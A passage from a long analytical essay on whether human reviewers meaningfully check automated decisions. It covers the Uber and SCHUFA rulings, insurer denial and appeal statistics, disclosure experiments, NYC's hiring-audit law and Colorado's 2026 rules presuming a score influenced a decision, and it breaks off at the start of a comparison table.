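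However, neither body found that the missing reasons caused the harm. Dutch law at the time was so strict that parents could have to repay a whole year's benefits over a small error. An official who knew exactly why the model had flagged a family might still have demanded a repayment that ruined them financially.

### What persuaded the court in the Uber case

The person affected by a decision usually can't see how carefully a reviewer worked. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this problem by looking at what the company could prove.

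Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that these were decisions based solely on automated processing, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that specialists then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

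On paper, Uber's human review is a stronger safeguard than most in this section, but the appeal judges treated the human involvement as little more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before it closed their accounts, and the messages it sent them were general. It also gave the court no proper information about the qualifications and knowledge of the people who had supposedly made the decisions.

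None of this directly shows that the specialists failed to use their judgement. They could both have studied the trip data carefully and then sent a standard message. But if they had, Uber should have been able to produce some evidence of this, such as notes on an individual driver or an account of what the reviewers considered. The court held the lack of such evidence against Uber, which alone had the records, rather than against the drivers.

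Uber said it was disappointed that the court hadn't recognised its "meaningful human review", and added that the ruling concerned only a few drivers in specific circumstances. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying with the ruling.

The plaintiffs in the American cases have a harder job because they have to build their own account of what happened inside the company. They have spent about three years obtaining documents and witnesses. Cigna alone has produced nearly 2.1 million pages.

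### How common this is

These cases show that an organisation can set up a review in which agreement takes almost no effort, but not how many organisations do. Each case became public because somebody leaked a document, filed a request or suffered enough harm to sue. Journalists might find two insurers with targets like those reported at naviHealth whether 20 out of 1,000 insurers had them or 500 did.

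Cigna may not have been unusual. Insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems existed throughout the industry, and Muney said that his group had built one at UnitedHealthcare before he joined Cigna. UnitedHealthcare didn't directly say whether it had such a system. A few executives' accounts don't establish how common these systems were.

Successful appeals don't reveal the overall error rate either. STAT reports that most denials of skilled nursing care are eventually overturned, according to federal records, but this covers only the denials that somebody contested. Coverage of the Minnesota lawsuit puts the share of policyholders who appeal at 0.2%. At that rate, 1,000 denials lead to two appeals. If both succeed, the reversal rate is 100%, but we know next to nothing about the other 998 people. Those who appeal may have stronger cases than the rest, or they may just have more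 energy and help from family.

Measuring how common these practices are would be easier than measuring how many decisions are wrong. Without redoing any cases, a regulator could pick organisations at random and ask whether reviewers can open the full file, whether rejecting a recommendation takes more steps than accepting it, and what managers measure.

### Who takes the blame

The reviewer's name is on the decision, whatever the organisation's rules. The refusal letter van Terheyden received had the signature of a doctor who, according to ProPublica, had probably spent about a second on the decision.

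The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human in a complex automated system may, by accident or by design, become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions" (quoted in Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*). Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, who took much of the blame for accidents to which the automation's design had also contributed.

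The idea is about blame, which people often confuse with mistakes. The Dovetail article gives as an example the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased AI made clinicians about 11 points less accurate. The experiment is a good example of people following bad advice, but nobody in it was held responsible for anything, so it can't show that the clinicians took the blame for the machine.

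These cases don't fit the idea of a crumple zone especially well. The policyholders are suing Cigna and UnitedHealth, not the doctors who signed the refusals, and the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority. The press did name individual Cigna doctors, so they didn't escape blame entirely. A crumple zone seems more likely where one professional made one identifiable decision and a patient was badly hurt.

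A 2026 experiment in the journal *Nature Health* tested such a situation. Its 282 participants acted as jurors in a hypothetical case against a radiologist who had used AI to read a scan. Nearly 75% found fault with the radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If each version had half the participants, the 22-point gap is about four times the standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

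A radiologist often doesn't choose between these procedures. A hospital that wants to read more scans may decide on a single reading, and the jurors' answers suggest that the doctor would then get more of the blame if something went wrong. This is close to what Elish had in mind. But more than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who read the scan twice, and real jurors would hear days of evidence and argue with each other before deciding.

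The more careful procedure may also protect the doctor more than the patient. It is a kind of cognitive forcing, which did not help the people who listened to heart sounds. In a benefits office, it might make the officer look more diligent if a case went to court. It would also record every time she changed a correct answer.

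## Studies of disclosure: whether information rights change decisions

The drivers who sued Uber had a court to ask questions for them, but most people who lose a payment or are turned down for a job have only a letter. Information rights are meant to make that letter useful. If a claimant knows that a score played a part in the decision and what raised it, she can object without having to find out how the officer spent the nine minutes on her case.

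A right to information about a decision could change decisions in three ways. The officer might read the file more carefully before she signs because she expects questions about it (*anticipation*). The claimant might use the information to get her payment back (*correction*). Or a court, a regulator or a newspaper might notice a pattern in hundreds of objections like hers, and the agency would have to change (*accumulation*).

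Correction is the easiest to measure because agencies count appeals. Anticipation could do far more good because it would also protect people who never open the letter, but researchers can detect it only by comparing decisions made with and without the information right. Accumulation can work even if every individual objection fails.

### What the EU's top court requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known in the court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. When she asked how it worked, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

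In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that under the GDPR, an organisation must explain to a person subject to an automated decision the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that they can understand which of their data it used and how. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation must provide this explanation even if the system is complicated. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

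For the claimant with a fraud score of 87, such an explanation might read, "If the address on your claim had matched the tax register, your score would have been 57." She would see that her move had raised her score, and could send in her tenancy agreement.

An organisation that regards part of the answer as a trade secret must show that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases, which the Court ruled it could not do.

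The ruling concerns what the affected person learns and does not require a reviewer to open the tenancy agreement, spend a minimum amount of time on the objection or write down what they considered. An agency could send the claimant a perfect explanation and receive her reply, and an officer could still confirm the suspension after a glance at the score.

The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means under Article 22, so an agency whose officer signs the decision can still argue that it doesn't apply. The EU Court of Justice made that argument harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which treats a credit score as a decision in itself if the company receiving it relies heavily on it.

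CK's case also shows that enforcing a right to information can take more persistence than most people would give to a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR, and that decision became final, but the agency gave her no further information. The city authority responsible for enforcement then turned her down because it thought the agency had already told her enough. More than five years after her victory, the EU court's ruling sent the case back to Vienna, because the national court has to decide the dispute itself, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

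### Twelve corrections out of 500

Suppose an agency makes 500 wrong decisions in a year and writes to everyone affected. If 60% of them read the notice (300 people), 10% of those ask for the reasons (30), half of those contest the decision (15), and 80% of those succeed (12), the agency corrects 2.4% of its mistakes, even though most challenges succeed.

Fairer hearings would barely help here, since the agency would correct only 15 mistakes instead of 12 even if every contest succeeded. Better explanations would reach only the 30 people who ask for one. The agency would do more good by printing the reasons on the notice so nobody has to ask. If even 10% of the 300 readers then contested the decision, the agency would receive 30 contests and make 24 corrections.

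With the same numbers, the officer has little to fear from signing carelessly. People contest 15 of the 500 wrong decisions, or 3%. If each contest takes her an hour, a wrong decision adds 1.8 minutes of work on average. In the cost-of-checking model, with 4% of recommendations wrong and a 50% chance of detecting an error, avoiding that work justifies 0.04 × 0.5 × 1.8 minutes of checking per file, or about two seconds. If people contested every wrong decision, it would justify 72 seconds.

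A reviewer may care about the claimant as well as her own time. But an agency that relies on reviewers to anticipate objections needs those objections to be much more common, or much more burdensome for the reviewers whose decisions prompt them.

### What American insurance appeals can tell us

Some of the best data on real appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans in the naviHealth case. These plans require doctors to get advance approval for many treatments. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software recommended them, so they are evidence about how people use a right to object, not about automation.

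KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. That is roughly 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all refusals.

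The appeal rate here is much higher than the 0.2% reported in coverage of the Minnesota lawsuit, probably in part because a doctor can file the appeal. Even so, nearly nine in ten refusals were not appealed.

The 80.7% covers only the refusals that somebody contested, so it is not an error rate, as with the nursing-care appeals that STAT reported. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's watchdog (HHS OIG), avoids this problem by using a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimates that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

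If the same share of refusals was wrong in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests. Mistaking the overturn rate for the error rate would give 3.3 million.

The 380,000 reversals equal about 70% of the number of mistakes, but they probably corrected a smaller share. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document, and the inspectors might not have counted the original refusal as wrong. The two figures also come from different years and different groups of insurers.

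Overturn rates vary widely by type of care. The first three rows below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), which draws on two further reports by the watchdog. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
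| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

People who appealed a refusal of nursing care almost always won, while those who appealed a refusal of a long-term care hospital mostly lost. But people refused a long-term care hospital were far more likely to appeal, so insurers reversed a similar share of refusals for both types of care.

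The 95% figure suggests that something went wrong in the original reviews. naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the June 2024 sample behind HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. Like the Senate figures, these concern admission, not the reported targets for length of stay.

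KFF offers a different, perhaps less damning explanation. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating, so the insurer may prefer to give in. It can then take care only with the 18% of refusals that somebody appeals. The insurer would be anticipating the independent review, but only after an appeal, which is too late to help most patients.

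The watchdog has suggested that automatic outside review makes insurers look harder at first appeals. Figures for 2025 loosely fit this idea. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. Of the three, only Medicare Advantage has automatic outside review.

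The three groups of patients differ in many other ways, though, and UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed Medicaid refusals without any automatic review. The 67% figure covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, so the apparent fall from 80.7% the year before may not be real.

### A request that worked nearly as well as a bribe

The strongest evidence that an information right can change official behaviour by itself comes from a randomised experiment in the slums of New Delhi, where poor households need a ration card to buy subsidised food. Peisakhin and Pinto (2010) compared four groups of ration card applicants in *Is transparency an effective anti‐corruption strategy?* One group only submitted the application. A second attached a letter of support from a local charity, a third filed a request under India's freedom of information law to ask what had happened to their application,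 and a fourth paid a bribe.

The information request was almost as effective as the bribe. The letter of support had little effect, so officials were probably not just responding to a sign that somebody was watching.

This result was not obvious. Peisakhin explains in *Transparency and Corruption* (2012) that transparency might do nothing for the poorest people in a very hierarchical society, where officials have little reason to fear them.

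The details of the law probably explain much of it. India's Right to Information Act gives officials 30 days to answer most requests. An official who fails to answer without good reason can be personally fined 250 rupees a day, up to 25,000 rupees. The request also concerns one identifiable application. The officer in the calculation above faced a 3% chance that anyone would ask about a wrong decision, but this official has already been asked and must answer by a deadline, and the easiest response is to issue the card.

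This is also why the result may not carry over to the benefits office. An official who has left an application in a drawer has no good answer when asked what happened to it. But a benefits officer can truthfully reply, well within 30 days, that the address didn't match and the claimant's income had fallen, and still leave the payment suspended. The Indian request fixed a delay without requiring anyone to change their mind about a case.

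Some of the gain may also have come from delaying other applicants. If officials process a fixed number of cards each week, a person who files a request moves up the queue and someone else moves down. The advantage would then shrink as more people filed requests.

An experiment with English parish councils, the lowest level of local government, found a similar effect of legal force. For *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, Worthy, John and Vannoni (2017) sent thousands of councils either an informal request for information or one that invoked the Freedom of Information Act. The legal request was more than twice as effective at getting councils to supply the information. The experiment did not measure whether councils made different decisions afterwards.

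Information that tells people what they are owed can also help without any formal request. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2016) tested, in over 550 Indonesian villages, the effect of mailing eligible households cards with details of a subsidised rice programme. Eligible households received 26% more subsidy in villages with the cards. Ineligible households received no less, so the extra came from rice that would otherwise have leaked out of the programme.

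The cards did not show how local officials had reached their decisions. A family only had to compare the details on the card with what it received, which is much easier than working out whether a credit score gave the right weight to one's postcode.

### The case against mandatory notices

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect most notices about automated decisions to fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that lawmakers constantly require organisations to disclose information, and that these requirements hardly ever work because people don't read the disclosures, don't understand them or don't use them. They think simpler wording doesn't solve this, because each notice competes with all the others for people's attention. A person who could easily read one clear page about a fraud score will not read one from every company she deals with.

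*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring software in New York, cites an estimate that reading the privacy notices people receive would take each person hundreds of hours a year. It also cites evidence that disclosure can backfire. For example, equal opportunity statements can reduce applications from minority job seekers and encourage applicants to reveal things that then count against them.

The Indonesian experiment is good evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since mailing people a card clearly changed what they received. Disclosure can also work when few people read it. If one journalist or lawyer reads a company's notice and challenges the company, others can benefit. But a family that depends on subsidised rice has an obvious reason to read the card and only one number to check. Few notices about automated decisions are like that, so the objection still applies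 to notices that people scroll past while applying for a job.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit each year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. The law does not forbid tools that favour one group. The idea is that applicants will avoid unfair employers, and that employers will choose fairer tools to keep them.

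For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Students often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. The published audits explained too little to help an applicant decide anything.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an audit can be missing for innocent reasons. The employer may not use such a tool, or may send the notice by email. It may also have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, as 23 of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions said. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Whether an employer must notify applicants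 therefore depends on how it uses the tool, so two firms with identical software can have different obligations.

As with Article 22 of the GDPR, an employer can escape the duty by saying that a person makes the real decision, and applicants can't check whether the recruiter does more than click "approve".

Employers also seem to have been selective about which audits they published. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, the level at which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. But in interviews for a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The city's fines could in theory reach about $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

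Later counts are also low. By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) had found 116 audits in 44 reports, after searching for hundreds of hours. The audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

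Gerchick and colleagues also show that missing data can hide how large a disparity is. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass the screening. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.84, which looks acceptable. But if another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women who failed, the true ratio is 0.70.

The city did not make up for the lack of public pressure either. New York State's Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors criticised how the city's consumer and worker protection agency handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency did little to look for violations itself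 and has since promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

The law changed at least one employer's behaviour. *Null Compliance* reports that a company said it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York in order to comply. Nobody knows whether this led to better hiring, because the recruiters who took over might be more biased than the software, and no law requires an audit of them.

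### A warning instead of an explanation

Wisconsin warns judges about risk scores that defendants can't fully examine. Eric Loomis, a defendant with a high risk score, argued that he couldn't challenge it because its developer kept the method secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed the secrecy but required sentencing reports with such a score to include a written warning to the judge. The warning states, among other things, that the method is a trade secret and that studies have raised questions about whether the scores treat minority defendants fairly.

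*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether the court's warnings about a risk score change people's decisions. American laypeople with jury experience judged past cases using the score, with or without the warnings. The warnings changed their estimates of how likely the defendants were to reoffend, but not their decisions about bail. The warnings also didn't make them better at recognising which defendants would reoffend.

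Judges might respond differently from laypeople, and Wisconsin's warning is for sentencing, not bail. But the result is unsurprising, because the warning is identical in every case. A judge who reads that the score may be unreliable still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low for a particular defendant. Loomis might have been able to tell his judge if he had known what the score was based on.

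### When records reach someone who can act

An information right that rarely helps individuals could still expose a bad system. Privacy International used freedom of information requests to learn how the Home Office's immigration tool treats rejections, and appeal records helped the American watchdog single out naviHealth.

Publishing records is not enough, however. An Indian public works programme posts every spell of employment online, so anyone can look up who got work. *De Jure versus De Facto Transparency* (Jeong, Shenoy and Zimmermann, 2023) linked millions of these records to local election results. In the year after a close election, the winners received three times as many days of work as the losers or typical villagers. Since winners and losers of close elections should otherwise be similar, the most likely explanation is that politicians gave themselves jobs even though the records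 were public.

Massachusetts had more success with insurers' refusals. In 2025 the state ordered insurers to submit detailed figures on their approval requirements, including the number of requests for each type of service. KFF reports that the state then banned insurers from requiring approval for many treatments, including physiotherapy and scans for cancer patients. For some of these, insurers had received many requests and approved nearly all of them.

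Massachusetts abolished reviews that seldom changed the outcome, but it did not make anyone review requests more carefully. Abolishing them was sensible if the rare refusals weren't preventing much unnecessary treatment. The state could do this because it had asked for figures it could compare and had the power to change the rules. Under the federal scheme, insurers post mostly percentages on their own websites, in any format. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appealed refusals doesn't have to state whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

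### What has to come with the right

The ration-card applicants in New Delhi and the job seekers in New York both had a legal right to information. Each applicant could put a question to an official who had to answer by a set date and could be penalised for failing to. The job seekers had to find a document that the employer might not have published, about a tool that the employer might have decided was exempt, and could then do little except apply elsewhere. No study has tested these conditions one at a time, but if they explain the difference in results, a right to information needs a definite duty to answer and a penalty that somebody will impose. Someone other than the organisation that owes the information would also need to decide whether it is owed.

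For judgements like the benefits officer's, the claimant needs more than a prompt and honest answer. Someone with the time and authority to change the decision also has to consider the claimant's reply, preferably someone other than the officer who signed the proposal. Automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage at least gives insurers a reason to take an appeal seriously, but it happens only after a patient or doctor has objected.

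It also matters who is harmed by delay. Dun & Bradstreet lost nothing by leaving CK without an answer, and the benefits agency saves money for as long as the payment is suspended. If the payment continued until an officer had dealt with the objection, the agency would have a reason to read the tenancy agreement quickly. Some fraudsters would object just to keep the money coming, so the agency would need to limit how long payments could continue during an objection.

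## Trials of remedies, and laws that ask for proof of review

Someone at the agency still has to read a claimant's objection properly, however quickly it arrives. Researchers have tested several ways to make reviewers more careful, and a few lawmakers now want evidence that a review took place.

### Answering before the score appears

The best-known experiment on cognitive forcing is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. An AI suggested a replacement, sometimes a bad one. Some participants saw the suggestion straight away, while others had to answer first, wait, or click a button before it appeared.

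Participants who faced one of these obstacles accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the obstacles were more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking than to those who don't. The low ratings matter because staff can easily get around a procedure they dislike. An officer who has to enter a decision before she sees the score could type "pay" for every case and then change her answers to match the system's.

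Cognitive forcing can also make people more independent without making them better at spotting errors. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They took no longer to complete the task, but they found the AI less useful.

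Whether that kind of independence helps depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose forcing makes reviewers 10 percentage points less likely to accept any recommendation. If half of 100 recommendations are wrong, reviewers catch five more errors and reject five more correct recommendations. If only four are wrong, they catch 0.4 more errors and reject 9.6 more correct recommendations. In the second case, forcing is worthwhile only if the agency considers a missed error at least 24 times as bad as a wrongly rejected recommendation.

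Forcing didn't help in the heart-sound experiment, even though half the recommendations were wrong and there were plenty of errors to catch. The one clear success involved laypeople and pictures of food, and the results from people with medical or veterinary training were much less encouraging.

### Having to justify the decision

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that students in a simplified flight simulation made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. But a similar earlier experiment with professional pilots, reported by Mosier and colleagues in *Automation Bias* (1998), found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference.

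The pilots who *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them careful, or they may have been careful people who describe themselves as responsible. Airline pilots also already risk their licences and their lives if they make mistakes, so being held accountable by an experimenter may not have added much.

An agency can easily tell an officer that she is accountable for accuracy, but finding out how accurate she is takes a lot of work. If the agency relies on objections from claimants, and they contest only 15 of 500 wrong decisions, as in the earlier example, it can't hold anyone to account for the other 485. To measure her accuracy, it would have to redo some of her files, or plant errors and count how many she catches.

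### Planting errors on purpose

Airports already use planted errors to test screeners. Their security scanners can insert the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and record whether the screener notices it.

Planted errors may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools among pictures of other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more of the rare targets afterwards, when the feedback had stopped.

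But the practice made people more willing to report a target, not better at telling targets from distractors. Benefits officers given similar practice might catch more wrong recommendations but also overturn more correct ones.

One fake file a day would take the officer nine minutes, or 2% of her time. After 20 working days, she would have seen 20 planted errors. If she had caught 12, her measured catch rate would be 60%, but her true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The agency could learn something useful about a whole office in a month, but it would need most of a year to judge one officer.

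A planted file must never stop a real payment or let the officer learn to recognise fakes. Its errors must also resemble those the system really makes, because an agency that plants only glaring mistakes will overestimate how many real errors its officers catch.

### A second reader

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulation followed wrong automated instructions (commission errors) and missed problems the automation hadn't flagged (omission errors) as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

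The crew members worked together, so each could rely on the other as well as on the machine. Two readers working independently should do better. If each catches 60% of wrong recommendations and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. But if both see the score and it misleads them in the same way, they could both miss the same 40%.

A second reading also takes time from the first. Two officers sharing 100 files can spend nine minutes on each file if only one of them reads it, or four and a half minutes each if both do. If it takes six minutes to find the tenancy agreement, adding a second reader makes the review worse, because neither officer has time to find it.

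European breast cancer screening programmes often have two radiologists read every mammogram. To test whether the second reading is worthwhile, Lång and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading*, randomly assigned about 80,000 Swedish women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI scored the images and most then went to a single radiologist. The AI-supported procedure found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard double reading, and cut the number of readings by 44%.

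That result supports sensible deference to the AI. A hospital that spent its budget on two human readers for everyone would apparently have found fewer cancers, though the result doesn't show how often the single radiologist caught the AI's mistakes.

### Smaller caseloads

The patent study showed what happens when examiners lose time, while a pilot by Germany's employment agency comes closer to showing the effect of giving staff more time. The agency hired 490 extra caseworkers for 14 of its 779 local offices. In *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?* (2016), Hainmueller and colleagues found that unemployment fell in those areas and people found work faster. Savings on benefits covered the extra wages after about ten months.

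Caseworkers did change how they worked when they had fewer clients, despite Lipsky's reasons for doubt. But they used some of the extra time to monitor jobseekers more closely, and they imposed more sanctions. A benefits officer with 25 files instead of 50 might look harder for fraud, which would not help the claimant who moved house. The pilot also involved no automated recommendations, and the agency did not choose the 14 offices at random, so the pilot is better evidence that lower caseloads can pay for themselves than that they fix rubber-stamping.

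### Knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that a doctor's involvement does not by itself make medical AI safe. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they say the doctor must understand the system, have enough time to assess its output, be allowed to disagree with it, and be able to act on that disagreement in practice.

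Transparency helps with only the first condition, and usually meets only part of it. The officer may know exactly how the fraud score works and still know nothing about the claimant's new tenancy. This knowledge also doesn't give her more time, the authority to overrule her manager, or a "reject" button on her screen.

A reviewer can have one of the last two conditions without the other. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a lump in the thyroid to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. She has the right to disagree, but she then has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and she may be liable for the delay if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the flag avoids all of that, though the patient may then undergo unnecessary treatment.

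The four conditions are a framework rather than an experimental result, and they all concern capacity. The listeners in the heart-sound experiment met the last three and still followed many wrong answers. But they lacked important knowledge, because nobody told them that the system had got worse. Telling reviewers about a system's recent accuracy might help them more than another explanation of how it works.

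### From "was there a human?" to "what did the human do?"

How older laws apply mostly depends on whether a human took part in the decision. This gives organisations an easy loophole, as the benefits agency's argument about Article 22 shows. The EU's top court narrowed it in the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it about her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information about its method, and argued that it produced the score but the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

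In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person could be left without an explanation. The credit agency would have no duty to explain because it didn't make the decision, and the lender couldn't explain because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The Court did not have to establish how long anyone at the bank had looked at the application. But the test leaves room for argument when a careful lender's decisions often match an accurate score, because the two can match without either depending on the other.

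Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also relaxes the restrictions on many automated decisions, as long as organisations provide safeguards such as information, human intervention and a chance to object.

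In its guidance, the UK Information Commissioner's Office expects reviewers to weigh up the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to disagree. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

Arizona took a narrower approach with House Bill 2175, which applies from July 2026. Before a health insurer refuses a claim or a request for advance approval on grounds of medical necessity, a medical director must review the refusal individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Signing refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would be hard to reconcile with that wording. But the law sets no minimum review time,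 so a director could still open files one by one and approve each refusal in a few seconds.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado goes furthest in asking organisations for evidence. In May 2026, the state replaced its 2024 AI law with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (the ADMT Act), which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Act applies when a system's output "materially influences" certain decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, homes or insurance. It has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026).

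The Attorney General's department adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the organisation reviewed it before or while deciding.

The earlier August draft was easier on business. Its presumption applied only if the system's output also matched the outcome, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that such a match doesn't show that the output caused the decision.

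Suppose a tool and a manager each reach the right yes-or-no answer about 80% of applicants, independently of each other. They will agree about 68% of the time even if the manager never sees the tool's answer. The adopted rule seems to account for this chance agreement by applying when the manager has seen the score, rather than when the manager agrees with it. The employer can then try to show that the score made no real difference, which is sensible because the employer has the records.

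Rule 6.3 describes what that evidence can look like. It includes evidence that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject.

It also helps if the employer made a decision inconsistent with the tool's output. That is strong evidence that the employer reviewed that applicant, but it doesn't show that the employer read anyone else's application.

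The rules include an example in which a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The state still presumes that the score mattered. The manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't rebut it.

Most hiring falls somewhere between those two cases. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes a hypothetical employer with several hundred applications, whose manager mainly interviews the people at the top of an AI ranking. If she interviews ten of 300 applicants, she will have good evidence of independent review for those ten. She will have none for the 290 she never read about, who are the people the tool is most likely to have harmed.

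Lenders complained about the August draft for a different reason. AFSA (2026) argued that a fixed policy, rather than a person's analysis, settles many high-volume credit decisions. It gave the examples of a past bankruptcy and a minimum credit score. The first example works well, because the score doesn't matter if the lender refuses everyone who recently went bankrupt. The second is much weaker, because a lender that refuses everyone below a minimum score has made the score decisive, roughly as in the SCHUFA case.

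### Good review can cost people their information

California's rules on automated decisions also start to apply on 1 January 2027. They cover a system only if the business uses it without "human involvement". Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this phrase has a three-part test, which is in the table with the other laws.

| Law | What makes the human review count | Mentions time? | What follows if it counts |
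|---|---|---|---|
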